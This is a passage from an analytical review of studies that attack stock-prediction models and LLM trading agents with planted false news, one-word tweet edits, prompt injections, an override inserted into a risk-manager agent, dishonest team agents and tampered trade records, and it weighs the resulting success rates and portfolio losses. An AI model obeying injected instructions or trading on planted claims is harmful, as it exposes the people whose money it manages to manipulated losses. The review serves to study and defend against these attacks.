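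Without any attack, the small Llama model averaged −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in the control experiment. This gap of nearly 2 points is a reason for caution, because it is larger than the 1.28-point shift that changes in number format caused in the same model. Something other than the attack evidently has a large effect in these simulations, although the effect of the stagnation comment is large enough to stand out in both experiments.

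The size of this effect almost certainly doesn't carry over to models that read filings. When a pricing model cuts its price, the cut appears in its own history the next round, and its rival responds. In the two-firm markets, the rival's price moved by 83% to 99% as much as the target's. A small initial error can therefore grow over 300 rounds, while an analyst model gives one judgement on one document. The pricing model's input is also short, so a single sentence is prominent in it.

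The type of error does seem relevant, because the models had data that determined the right answer and were still swayed by an adjective that added no information. A model analyzing a filing is in a similar position, since management commentary surrounds the accounts with descriptions of "strong" or "resilient" performance. But this commentary can be informative, as the earnings-call results suggest, so the model is right to give it some weight.

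That also limits the most effective defence, which was to delete the comment before it reached the model. Doing so raised GPT-4o's index from −1.88 to 0.08, still below the original 0.61. An investor could delete all management commentary in the same way, but would lose much of the reason for using a language model. Limiting how far the price could move helped GPT-4o only a little and made Haiku's result worse.

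### More articles, less accurate forecasts

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) studied systems that search the news and estimate the probability of an event. The study used 500 questions whose answers were already known, 17.4 million news articles, and three forecasters built on small open models. Each forecaster retrieved articles, kept those it rated relevant, summarised them and combined five separate estimates.

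One fabricated article per question moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across 50%, and ten per question moved 89%. Whether the article carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website made no difference. These articles contain invented facts, so they are planted claims, like the false news other researchers have fed to trading agents.

As a control, Lu and Zhang also added five balanced articles on the subject. On average, these raised the probability by only 0.03 to 0.07. Yet the articles moved between 17% and 32% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, depending on the forecaster and the direction, compared with about 12% when the researchers reran one forecaster with nothing added. Balanced text therefore affected individual forecasts, though much less than invented evidence did.

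Part of the reason is that these forecasters treated the amount of coverage as evidence. Their average probability rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. A company that repeats the same good news in its press release, filing and earnings call might benefit in the same way, but this study did not test repetition of true statements.

The forecasters were also inaccurate. Answering 15% to every question would have been more accurate than any of them. With news articles, the simplest forecaster gave an average probability of 0.49, very close to the threshold for a flip. As with the stock predictors, many of these forecasts must have been easy to flip. Stronger models may do better, so the percentages are a weak guide to how a current commercial model would respond to a filing.

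A filing also differs from a news search because one company writes the whole document and is legally liable for false statements in it. The company has less freedom to invent facts than an anonymous website, but far more control over emphasis, order and repetition.

### Does a long document dilute the edit?

The average 10-K has more than 60,000 words, according to Alpha Architect, an asset manager. In a filing that long, swapping a few words barely changes a dictionary score.

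A language model picks out material relevant to the question rather than averaging over every word in the filing, and many systems pass it only the most relevant passages. Suppose a system splits a filing into 200 passages of equal length and gives the model the best ten. A reworded passage is 0.5% of the filing but, if selected, 10% of what the model receives. The protection against rewording then depends on how much else the model receives about the same subject.

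Lu and Zhang found that fabricated articles moved a forecast more when they ranked higher in the search results. The forecast moved by 0.26 when one ranked first and by 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was between seventh and twentieth, and it hardly moved when the search returned none of them. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median almost removed the effect of a single fabricated article, but five of them still moved 52% of eligible forecasts because they could account for most of the individual forecasts. An investor could use the same method on sections of a filing. It should work against one reworded passage but would do little if the company had adjusted the tone of every section.

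A longer filing also gives a company more passages whose wording could sway a model. If only one passage in a hundred can change a model's conclusion through its wording, a filing of 200 passages has about two. The company can also move bad news, without rewording it, to a place where the model is less likely to use it, as Levy's students do. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025), which tests question answering on long financial documents, suggests why this could work. All the models it covers were better at giving a suitable answer than at declining to answer when the document lacked the information, so a model that overlooks the bad news may give a confident answer instead of reporting a gap.

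A full filing contains the accounts, the notes and often last year's figures, so a model can check a cheerful description against the numbers, which it couldn't do with only a headline. It is unclear whether models make this check without being asked.

No known controlled test has reworded or reordered a full filing, kept its facts, and measured whether a language model's judgement of the company changed. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) compares five chat models on the business sections of 10-Ks from seven large technology companies, but it varies the prompt and leaves the filings unchanged. *Expect the Unexpected* alters the documents, but with scanning errors.

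Such a test would be fairly inexpensive to run. Accountants could confirm that two versions of a filing support the same conclusion, and researchers could run each version many times to separate the effect of the wording from the model's ordinary variation. *Expect the Unexpected* provides a suitable scoring method, which counts a model as robust on a question only if its answer is acceptable under every variation. This is stricter than an average and fits better here, because a company publishes only one version of its filing and can choose the most flattering one.

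## Do language-model trading agents act on planted claims?

Anonymous social media accounts can make up facts, while a company that tailors its annual report to a model still has to get them right. To test how a trading agent responds to false news, Wang and Saxena added made-up items to the news about 15 American stocks and compared the agent's orders with and without them. The false evidence changed the order in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for prompt injection.

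How worrying this is depends on what a sensible trader would have done with the same text.

### The main experiment

The agent uses GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to trade with the trend by leaning towards buying when the price is above its recent averages and towards selling when it is below them. For each decision, the model receives the day's price, technical indicators (calculated from past prices and volumes), the agent's cash and holdings, and a block of news. Wang and Saxena first ran the agent on ordinary news with the model's randomness set to zero, which gave them one reference order per stock. On the day they chose, the agent bought five of the 15 stocks and did nothing with the other ten.

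The researchers wrote 25 items of false evidence and 20 prompt injections. They then added these to the news one at a time and ran the agent ten times for each combination of item and stock.

| Type of added text | Orders changed (%) |
|---|---|
| False evidence: a concrete event, such as an arrest | 79.1 |
| False evidence: invented technical indicators | 64.8 |
| False evidence: several invented sources that agree | 61.6 |
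| False evidence: a one-sided selection of facts | 52.5 |
| False evidence: a supposed change in investors' mood | 50.7 |
| Prompt injection: a claim to authority over the agent | 22.8 |
| Prompt injection: new instructions | 16.9 |
| Prompt injection: permission to break the trading rules | 8.9 |
| Prompt injection: misuse of tools | 6.7 |

False evidence and prompt injection are less distinct than the two averages suggest. A supposed change of mood is hardly a statement of fact, and the one-sided selections also tell the agent to consider nothing else, which makes them partly like prompt injection. The attempts to misuse tools could not work as intended because this agent has no tools, and excluding them raises the average for prompt injection to 16.2%. The ranking stays the same because even the weakest false evidence was more than twice as effective as the strongest prompt injection.

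In 95% of the successful runs, the agent switched between buying, selling and doing nothing. In the rest, it changed only the number of shares, but always by at least 67, so small adjustments to the order did not inflate the results.

The paper's total of about 10,000 decisions makes the evidence sound broader than it is. The main comparison accounts for 6,750 of them, all from a single trading day. Each test was run ten times with very little randomness, so the runs will mostly repeat the same answer, and the 62% comes from something closer to 375 separate tests (25 items on 15 stocks). Two items, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, changed the trading order for every stock in every run. Wang and Saxena sensibly count this as 15 successes out of 15 rather than 150 out of 150, and calculate that the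 true rate could be as low as 78%.

### The claim or the extra text?

Xie and colleagues never tested how an unaltered extra tweet would have affected their stock predictors. Wang and Saxena's controls are better, though not quite ideal. They reran the agent on ordinary news ten times per stock, and the order changed in 0 of 150 runs, so random variation can't explain the 62%. But any striking extra item might have changed some of the orders.

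A test using claims about the wrong company comes close to ruling out that the agents react to dramatic text alone. The test put seven claims that named Apple, Tesla or Amazon, unchanged, into the news for six other companies. This changed only 7% of the orders overall: 32% of those for Nvidia, 10% of those for Alphabet and none for the other four companies. The changes for Alphabet all followed false news about Amazon, its competitor in cloud services. Some of the changed orders may have been reasonable responses to the news.

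The agent's orders depend on which company a claim is about. The two most effective items originally referred only to "this company", and both still changed every order when the researchers used the company's ticker, as a real post would. An attacker therefore has to write a separate post for each stock, which is a minor obstacle.

### Removing the source or the urgency

In another test, Wang and Saxena varied the wording of five false claims, one feature at a time. In its original form, the claim about the chief executive's arrest changed the order in every run. When either its source or its urgent phrasing was removed, it never changed the order. Describing it as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%, while length made little difference. The researchers conclude that for claims like this "surface form matters more than content."

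This is a strong conclusion from very little data. The experiment tested each of the five claims on one stock, with five repeats, for a total of 175 runs across all the variants. Because the results vary so little between repeats, five are not much better than one. The fall from 100% to 0% therefore describes one claim about one company on one day, in an experiment where the average success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Running the same variants on all 15 stocks would have added little expense.

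The edits probably also changed the claim itself, although the researchers maintain that they did not. One phrase they removed as a source referred to a halt in trading, which is a separate fact that an investor can look up. They also removed "this morning" as an urgent phrase, but news from this morning is more useful to a trader than undated news, which the share price may already reflect. The shorter versions were less specific and gave a reader less reason to act.

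This result is therefore not comparable to FinBERT's trouble with a loss that "fell". An experienced trader would probably treat an unsourced, undated sentence about an arrest as a rumour and an attributed report as something to act on. If so, the edits changed the meaning of the text, and when a model responds to them, its output may depend on the strength of the evidence, as a person's judgement would.

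Even the size of the drop can be reasonable, because a moderate, justified change in belief can take a trader from always selling to never selling. Suppose an arrest would lower the share price by 10%, and a trader sells whenever the expected loss is more than 2%. If the trader gives the attributed report a 50% chance of being true, the expected loss is 5% and the trader sells. If the unattributed version has a 10% chance, the expected loss is 1% and the trader does nothing.

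This is arguably fragility, because an attacker can easily add these cues. A named source is good evidence when inventing one is risky, as it is for a newspaper that the source can contradict in public, but much weaker evidence in a post from an unknown account. The agent can't contact the investigators or check who wrote the text, so it should give the attribution little weight.

I think the agent is right to trust a sourced report more than an unsourced one, but wrong to trade on it without any confirmation. The wording test removed information along with style, so it can't show which of the two changed the agent's orders. A better test would swap one attribution for an equivalent one, or replace "this morning" with the time of day. If the orders still changed, the agent would be sensitive to wording in the same sense as FinBERT.

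Wang and Saxena contrast their result with that of Lu and Zhang, whose forecasters reacted the same way regardless of who had published an article. But Wang and Saxena removed the source mentioned in the story rather than changing the publisher, and a model could respond to that source while ignoring the publisher.

### What the agent was about to do

The order the agent would have placed without the attack strongly affected whether the attack counted as a success. Invented technical indicators changed 91% of the orders when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it would have bought. Wang and Saxena suggest that fake indicators can't contradict a purchase that the real ones already justify. A simpler explanation is that the researchers wrote the fake indicators to look like a reason to buy. An agent that was already going to buy would then do what the attacker wanted,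 but the attack would count as a failure because the order didn't change.

The same problem affects the results for agents that already owned the stock. Their reference order was already to sell, so false bad news could not make it more negative. The measured success rate was 0% for these agents, compared with 58% for agents without a position. The researchers rightly don't present the 0% as a sign of robustness.

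False events of the concrete kind worked in both situations. They changed every planned purchase and 69% of the decisions to do nothing.

A second set of 22 claims imitated events known to move share prices. Claims about regulators and courts changed 67% of the orders and claims about executives and insiders changed 64%, compared with 26% for vague stories about a company's prospects. Of the 543 changed orders, 87% moved in the direction the claim implied and only nine moved in the opposite direction. Most of the rest were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after bad news without going on to sell, which also helps the attacker.

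This is good evidence that the model interprets the claims correctly and acts on a false report of a regulatory decision as it should act on a true one. If the added text had only disrupted the model's processing, the orders would have moved in either direction about equally often, as they did for the vague stories, where only 52% of the changes matched.

The agent's trading instructions also affected how often planted claims changed its orders. In a test on five stocks, claims changed 70% of the orders when the prompt told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when it told the agent to trade only on very clear trends. The claims changed none of the cautious agent's orders for the three stocks it did not plan to buy, but they changed 70% of its orders for the two it was about to buy.

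### More headlines

Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines to the news for three stocks, and one false claim still changed the trading agent's order every time. Averaging sentiment scores, by contrast, dilutes a single false headline.

The extra headlines were easy to ignore, though, because they were general market commentary that the researchers generated from a pool of 12 items. None contradicted the claim. A company denial, or a genuine report that placed the chief executive at a conference that morning, would be a much better test of whether more news protects the agent. The researchers leave that for later work.

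### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena tested whether stronger models would resist by giving five of their most effective items to two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs per combination. The figures are percentages of changed orders. Two of the five items are concrete events, so that type counts twice in the average.

| Type of false evidence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
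|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete event | 100 | 93 | 43 |
| Supposed change of mood | 53 | 33 | 40 |
| Invented indicators | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Several agreeing sources | 53 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 65 | 44 | 45 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 have almost the same average but different weaknesses. Invented indicators and agreeing sources had no effect on GPT-4o. The researchers believe the model compared them with the real indicators in its input, which contradicted them. GPT-4o did hardly better than the small model against a false arrest, which nothing in the input contradicts. GPT-5 never acted on the false events for Apple and Microsoft, which it wasn't planning to buy, but it often did for the other three stocks.

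The GPT-5 figures are also less certain. Its randomness can't be turned down, so the reference order was the one it produced most often in three runs. Only GPT-4o-mini was tested over 150 runs with no attack. Some of the 45% may therefore be ordinary variation.

In all of these experiments, a marker flagged the false item as adversarial. A real attacker would omit the marker, so the researchers also placed 12 of their strongest claims at the top of the news as ordinary headlines.

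| Model | Flagged item (%) | Ordinary headline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 46 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the planted claims only while the flag was present. The item's position changed when the flag was removed, so the flag may not explain the whole difference. The researchers chose claims that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the second column isn't an estimate of how often an average false claim would succeed.

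The first column seems more damaging to me. A trader who acts on a report of an arrest that carries no warning may just be unlucky, but two of these models changed about 70% of their orders because of text that did carry one. That is much harder to defend as a sensible use of evidence than the response to a named source.

More recent models still act on planted claims. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a stock position to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold the whole position after one fake headline. They did the same when given a fake press release from 2000 that had wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of Emulex, an American company, in 16 minutes. Human investors fell for that hoax too, so the models did no worse than the market had. But by selling everything at once on one unconfirmed report, the models made no allowance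 for the report being wrong.

The same paper also simulates a market in which hundreds of agents trade as these models do. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the price in every run. This largely follows from the set-up, because every agent receives the headline and sells everything in one order within the same decision cycle. The simulation doesn't measure how closely real agents would move together.

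### Small changes to real news

*AutoRedTrader* tested milder false claims than a report of an arrest, using an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. The agent keeps a memory and retrieves news from a store of articles. The attack alters a figure, a cause or the direction of a price move in genuine articles, then rewrites any that a detector flags as suspicious. It also records which kinds of change affected the agent's earlier decisions and uses those more often.

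The altered articles made up 69% of what the agent retrieved but changed only 16 of its 60 daily decisions (26.67%). General-purpose methods for generating misinformation changed between nine and 13. These differences are small given so few days. The agent also stores its own past outputs, so one changed decision can influence the next, and a single false claim may account for several of the 16 changes.

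Some of the 16 changed decisions are not due to the news, because the attack also edits the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident or excessively afraid of losses. Nobody can do that by publishing an article. Without those edits, the attack changed 14 decisions, or 23%, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of false news.

Giving the agent a summary of recent price history reduced the number of decisions changed by altered articles from 16 to 11. Those articles' share of the news it retrieved also fell, from 69% to 42%, so relative to how much altered news it received, the agent changed its decisions about as often as before. The researchers interpret the result as greater resistance to misleading text, but price history seems to have helped mainly by changing which articles the agent retrieved.

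Besides memory, the studies differ in the asset, the model and above all the planted claims, so the gap between 23% and 62% doesn't mean that agents with a memory are safer. An altered growth figure gives a trader much less reason to act than a report of an arrest does.

### Is prompt injection always weaker?

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found the opposite ranking. Their system copies a popular published design in which several language models share the work of a trading desk. Analyst agents read the market data, news and social media, two researcher agents argue for and against buying, a trader agent proposes an order, and a risk-manager agent makes the final decision. They ran it on four large technology stocks and Bitcoin for the first quarter of 2026, after the models' training data ended.

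An attack counted as successful only if it produced the order the attacker wanted on a day when the system would otherwise have chosen something else. Replacing 10% of the news articles with false ones succeeded in 21.8% of cases when the attacker wanted the system to sell and 19.1% when the attacker wanted it to buy. Attaching instructions to genuine social-media posts succeeded in 29.8% and 24.0% of cases, respectively.

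These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the two attacks worked about equally well in this system. They are also hard to compare directly because the false news went to one analyst and the instructions to another. Still, the results show that prompt injection can harm trading agents. Wang and Saxena tested familiar types of injection on one small model with a strict prompt, and their 14% may reflect those choices as much as the attack itself.

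Na and colleagues also tried attacks from inside the system. Adding an override to the risk manager's input succeeded in more than 95% of cases, since no other agent checks the final decision. Replacing one of the two researcher agents with a dishonest one succeeded in 42% to 53% of cases. Both attacks require far more access than a public account provides.

Flooding the news with false articles was far less effective. Raising the share of these articles from 10% to 40% increased the success rate for buy orders from 19.1% to 28.4%. Doubling the share to 80% added only 2.2 percentage points.

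### Does a team of agents catch the falsehood?

Wang and Saxena compared their single agent with three kinds of team on eight stocks. In the first, a news analyst passes a summary to a risk evaluator, who passes it to the trader. In the second, three analysts report to an aggregator, which writes one assessment for the trader. In the third, three analysts debate for two rounds and the trader receives the whole discussion. All four arrangements end with the same trading prompt.

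False evidence changed 75% of the single agent's orders, compared with 28% for the chain, 9% for the aggregator and 74% for the debating team, all measured against the single agent's reference orders. The debating team's figure was 84% when measured against its own reference orders, which is worse than the single agent's.

The researchers argue that debate creates a false consensus. All three analysts read the same news and start from the same false claim, so the trader receives three opinions that appear to confirm each other. With an aggregator, the claim reaches the trader as one cautious sentence in a longer assessment. This made the trader less likely to act on the claim but did not filter it out, since the claim still appeared somewhere in the team's internal messages in every run.

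That result is a clear success only if the trader still acts on true reports. The team with the aggregator receives the same news and indicators as the single agent, so if it ignores a false report of an arrest, it will also ignore a genuine first report in the same words. The researchers report almost no false alarms for this team, but they measured this on ordinary news, when only one stock in eight led to a trade at all. Neither result shows that the team still acts on true reports, because an agent that received no news would also score perfectly on both.

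A slower response may still be an acceptable trade-off for an ordinary investor, who is unlikely to act on genuine news before professional traders do anyway. But it defeats much of the purpose of a system meant to profit from breaking news. Replaying genuine reports of arrests and resignations alongside the false ones would show how much the aggregator reduces responsiveness to real news.

Na and colleagues compared other ways of turning three analysts' reports into one order. In this test, the market, social-media and news analysts each had their own sources, and only the news analyst received false articles. The table shows how often the system issued the order the attacker wanted.

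| How the team decides | GPT-4.1, sell (%) | GPT-4.1, buy (%) | Qwen3, sell (%) | Qwen3, buy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7 | 44.2 | 4.1 | 43.4 |
| Analysts revise, then combine | 1.7 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 85.4 |
| Each passes work to the next | 5.2 | 41.6 | 23.2 | 77.6 |
| One agent weighs all reports | 5.6 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

With GPT-4.1, a majority vote among three analysts was the best protection against a false reason to sell and the worst against a false reason to buy. The two honest analysts almost never voted to sell, so a single deceived analyst lost the vote. But on 44.6% of the days that counted, at least one of them already wanted to buy, and the deceived analyst supplied the second vote. The false reason to buy succeeded at almost the same rate, 44.2%, which rose to 68.7% when the researchers deceived two of the three analysts.

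Voting therefore protects a team only when most of its members have not received the false claim and would not choose the order the attacker wants on their own. All three analysts in the debating team had received the claim, so the team's failure is not surprising.

The arrangements rank differently in the Qwen3 columns, and none was best for both models and both directions. The last Qwen3 column covers as few as 45 cases per row because Qwen3 was already set to buy on most days. Repeated runs with GPT-4.1 typically differed by about four points, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

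Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, traced in more detail how false posts affected a team of agents, though only for Apple shares in November 2021. They fed a social-media analyst a steady supply of invented negative posts. Two other analysts, who covered news and company accounts, received nothing false, and a coordinator combined the three analysts' outputs. The researchers then measured how far each agent's numerical forecast moved.

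When 15% of the posts were false, the analyst's forecast fell by 0.78 and the coordinator's by 0.41. At 75%, the falls were 1.41 and 0.59, so most of the coordinator's fall had already occurred at 15%. A single agent that read everything itself did worse, with its forecast falling by 1.15 to 1.49.

Sua and colleagues describe this as damping, and the team of agents did reduce the effect. But if the coordinator had simply averaged the three analysts' forecasts, and only the analyst shown the false posts had changed its forecast, the coordinator's forecast would have fallen a third as much as that analyst's. It actually fell 42% to 53% as much. The other analysts' reports diluted the false posts, and there is no sign that the coordinator discounted the posts as unreliable.

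Two redesigned teams had mixed results. One used three coordinators with overlapping duties and a fourth that gave less weight to outliers. It reduced the fall in the final forecast to between 0.31 and 0.41. The other had one coordinator look for good news and another for bad news. With GPT-4o-mini, its final forecast fell by almost exactly as much as the ordinary coordinator's, but when the researchers repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model, this design roughly halved the fall.

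## How much money do the flipped decisions cost?

A flipped decision costs money only if somebody trades on it and the original decision would have done better. Success rates don't measure either condition, so four research teams have simulated portfolios managed with attacked models. When attacks changed only the news or tweets a model received, the results ranged from an additional loss of almost a third of the starting capital to a gain for the victim.

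### From success rate to accuracy

The best stock predictors are right about 60% of the time, and the strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried on Stocknet reversed 16.8% of its correct forecasts. If a model got 60 of 100 forecasts right, an attack with that success rate would leave about 50 right, no better than a coin toss.

This assumes that the 40 wrong forecasts stay wrong. In practice an attacker would also reverse some of them, and those become right. If a is the accuracy before the attack, s the share of right forecasts that flip and w the share of wrong forecasts that flip, then

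accuracy under attack = a · (1 − s) + (1 − a) · w

If a predictor is right 60% of the time and an attack flips 16.8% of both its correct and its wrong forecasts, accuracy falls only to 56.6%. If the attack still flips 16.8% of the correct forecasts but more than 25.2% of the wrong ones, it makes the predictor more accurate. This could happen because a well-calibrated model is on average less confident in its wrong forecasts, and less confident forecasts are easier to flip.

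Even a small drop in accuracy can be expensive. If every bet is the same size and every price moves by the same amount, expected profit is proportional to 2a − 1, where a is accuracy. This is the share of right forecasts minus the share of wrong ones. A drop in accuracy from 60% to 56.6% cuts this edge from 20 percentage points to about 13, so the attack removes about a third of the expected profit. The proportional loss is larger after trading costs, because they stay the same while the edge shrinks.

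Real price moves differ in size, though, and one 10% fall cancels five 2% rises. Only simulating the trades accounts for this.

### A portfolio that lost money anyway

Xie and colleagues simulated an investor who started with $10,000. Each day the investor divided the whole portfolio evenly among the stocks that Stocknet predicted would rise, then sold them at the next day's close. The investor never bet on a fall. The portfolio ended the test at 75% of its starting value without an attack and at 43% when the attacker added tweets with one changed word.

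The paper reports an additional loss of 32% of the initial $10,000. The attack took $3,200 of the $7,500 that the investor would otherwise have kept, or about 43%. But the strategy lost a quarter of the money even without an attack, and few investors would have kept using it long enough for the attack to have its full effect.

Suppose the investor buys ten stocks, of which six rise by 2% and four fall by 2%, for a gain of 0.40% that day. If an attack flips Stocknet's prediction for one of the six rising stocks, so that the investor doesn't buy it, the gain drops to 0.22%. If the attack instead leads the investor to buy an eleventh stock that falls by 2%, the gain drops to 0.18%. Either flip removes about half of the day's profit, and the losses compound because the investor reinvests the whole portfolio the next day.

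The paper's conclusion that "adding a quote tweet with only one word replaced" can cause this loss understates the size of the attack. The limit was one tweet per forecast, and the portfolio depended on many forecasts. If the researchers attacked every correct forecast in the test set, as they did when measuring success rates, the attack used roughly 820 tweets, and the investor lost about $4 per tweet.

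The test set is small, with 1,408 cases for 88 stocks, or 16 per stock, from seven separate periods within two years. It also leaves out days when a stock barely moved, so if the simulation used only these cases, each trade had a larger effect on the portfolio than it would in practice.

The profit chart lacks the most useful comparison, which is how much money random word swaps would have cost. The researchers found that these swaps reversed 4.5% of forecasts, but they charted only the clean portfolio and the two optimised attacks. The chart also has no line for holding all 88 stocks, which would show whether Stocknet or the market caused the initial 25% loss. In similar simulations with FinGRU and FinLSTM, swapping a word again cost more than deleting one. This gives that finding some further support, but all three models traded the same stocks in the same periods.

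### One altered day, fourteen months later

The system that Rizvani and colleagues built is a better test because it made money. It started with $1 million, traded ten large companies from February 2024 to April 2025, and gained 19.22% after trading costs. A version that used only prices gained 7.9%.

The researchers then altered one company's headlines on a single day, reran the whole simulation, and repeated this for every company and day with news. Look-alike letters, which stop the system from recognising the company, lowered the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points. That is $36,700, or almost a fifth of the profit. Hidden text, which makes the news look bad, lowered the return by an average of 3.18 points. The worst result was a loss of 17.7 points over the full 14 months, though the paper's abstract describes it as a reduction in annual returns.

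One day's altered headlines can still affect the portfolio a year later. The altered score stays in the system's seven-day average for a week, so it can change several orders. Each changed order leaves the system with different holdings and cash. The system buys all ten stocks from the same pool of cash and invests a fixed fraction of its capital in each new position, so later purchases change in size even when their signals don't. After a few weeks, the two runs can hold quite different portfolios even though they have received identical news since that day.

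Much of the measured loss may come from the portfolio's later path rather than the value of the missing news. Adding news to the system raised its return by 11.3 points over the whole 14 months. Yet look-alike letters in one company's headlines on one day removed a third of that gain on average, and in the worst case, Tesla on 28 February 2024, they removed more than the full 11.3 points. The same attack on Nvidia's headlines a day later raised the return by 4.58 points, the best result in the experiment. Hidden text had the same worst case, with the same day, company and size of loss. Both attacks most likely prevented the same purchase of Tesla shares and sent the portfolio down the same path.

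The researchers could have helped separate these effects by making a harmless change, such as removing one neutral headline or shifting one sentiment score by 0.01, and measuring how far the final return moved. They report no such control.

On average, the flipped decisions still seem to have a real cost. The look-alike attack changed the return by an average of 4.46 points if gains and losses both count as positive, and by −3.67 points if they offset each other. Total losses must therefore have been about ten times total gains, whereas random disturbances should help about as often as they hurt.

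But this holds only if the clean run was typical. If it was lucky, almost any disturbance would have lowered the return. There is some sign that it was lucky. When the researchers replaced FinBERT with nine other language models for the whole period and attacked nothing, the average gain was 16.6%, which is 2.7 points lower than in the clean run. Altering a single day of headlines lowered the return by not much more. The other models may be worse for this purpose, but the comparison is a reason to treat 3.67 points as an upper estimate of how much the attack itself lowers the return.

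The figures for those nine models also need care, because most are average absolute changes, which count a gain for the victim the same as a loss. By this measure, the look-alike attack moved the return by 0.5 points for o3 and 4.0 points for FinGPT.

### When the victim makes money

Wang and Saxena tested their trading agent on six stocks over two months, with $10,000 of the victim's own money and $10,000 borrowed for each stock. A single planted item made little difference to the victim's returns. False good news left the victim $30 better off on average, and a false report of the chief executive's arrest left it $125 better off, which shows that much of the result was chance.

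They then planted an item every day. The table shows how much the attack changed the victim's final account value and maximum drawdown, the largest fall in the account from an earlier peak.

| Stock | Repeated good news ($) | Change in drawdown (points) | Repeated bad news ($) | Change in drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −698 | +15.4 | +45 | −1.5 |
| Microsoft | +503 | +16.7 | 0 | 0.0 |
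| Google | +668 | +6.5 | −783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +823 | +3.4 | +353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +4,904 | +4.6 | −799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +1,654 | +0.7 | −670 | −4.7 |
| Average | +1,309 | +7.9 | −309 | −4.1 |

The agent made more money with false good news than without it, because each planted item led it to hold $16,000 to $17,000 of the stock, and most of these stocks then rose. False bad news kept the agent out of the same rising stocks, which cost it money but also made its account steadier. In a falling market, false good news would probably have lost the agent money and false bad news would probably have saved it money.

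Neither average is reliable. Micron accounts for more than half of the total gain, and without it the good-news average falls from $1,309 to $590. If the six stocks are treated as independent, the standard error is about $780 for the good-news average and $200 for the bad-news average, so chance could explain both. Shares also tend to rise and fall together, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The change in risk is a better measure of the harm than the change in profit. The Microsoft victim ended $503 ahead, but its account's largest fall from a peak was 16.7 percentage points greater than it would have been without the attack. The owner hadn't chosen that risk and was lucky to make money from it. The paper's main text is correct that the attacker controls the decision and the market determines whether it makes or loses money. The claim in one of the captions that the attacker "sets the sign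 of the victim's outcome" is therefore wrong.

### False news and two kinds of agent

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that traded for one month, starting with $5,000 and choosing from a technology-heavy set of about 100 American stocks. The tests covered adaptive agents, in which the language model decides which tools to use and what to do next, and procedural agents, which always go through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. The attack used fake news of crises and breakthroughs but left the prices real.

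| Measure | Adaptive, no added news | Adaptive, real news | Adaptive, false news | Procedural, false news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return (%) | 7.81 | 11.59 | 5.26 | 5.83 |
| Volatility (%) | 13.7 | 30.2 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) | 5.72 | 4.34 | 3.20 | 6.76 |
| Maximum drawdown (%) | 2.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Average size of the largest holding (% of portfolio) | 26.1 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 13.3 |

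The adaptive agent earned 6.33 points less with false news than with real news, or about $316. According to the description of the set-up, the false stories replaced the real ones, so the agent lost useful information as well as receiving bad information. With false news, it earned 2.55 points less than the agent that had no added news. On these figures, the absence of real news explains about 60% of the 6.33-point drop.

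Real news also made the agent take much larger risks. Its portfolio's volatility more than doubled, and a single stock at one point made up 80% of its holdings. With false news, the peak was 77%. The agent evidently made big bets on any exciting story, and these bets did better when the story was true.

Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.83% return under false news as close to its clean baseline, but they report no clean run of that agent for this comparison. In their other experiments, it earned 0.91% and 0.99% without an attack. Either those runs used a different set-up, or false news increased the agent's return about sixfold. Neither possibility supports the paper's conclusion that the fixed procedure partly protected the agent's profits. The agent's low drawdown is easier to explain, because it invested only 27% of its capital on average, compared with 69% for the adaptive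 agent under the same attack.

Attacks from inside the system had larger effects. Reversing the directional cues in the adaptive agent's instructions cut its return from 7.81% to 0.89%, and inserting fake trades into its records cut it to 1.88%. The procedural agent lost 61% when the researchers made shares it had already sold appear to still be in its portfolio, because it kept selling them. The equivalent attack on the adaptive agent hid its purchases from it, so it kept buying a rising stock. Like the repeated good news, this attack succeeded completely but increased its target's return, in this case to 9.83%.

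All of these figures cover one month, with one result per condition and no trading fees. The paper also converts them to annual rates, which turns the 11.59% gain into 280% a year. That annual return is unrealistic, and a one-month loss is also a poor guide to what an attack would cost over a year.

### How much the strategy matters

The strategy affects the cost of a flipped decision at least as much as the language model does. Wang and Saxena's agent has $16,000 in one stock and $10,000 of its own money, so it loses 3.2% of its capital if the stock falls by 2%. The procedural agent in *TradeTrap* loses less than 0.3% from the same fall in a typical largest holding. If the model made the same mistake in both cases, the first agent's owner would lose about 12 times as large a share of capital.

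The trading strategy also determines what kind of mistake a flip causes. The investor in Xie and colleagues' study never bet on a fall, so flipping a forecast from rise to fall could only make the investor miss a purchase. The system in Rizvani and colleagues' study can sell short, so reversing a strong positive signal can make it bet against a stock that then rises. Because of these differences, ranking the four attacks by the size of their losses would be misleading.

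### What if the trades moved the price?

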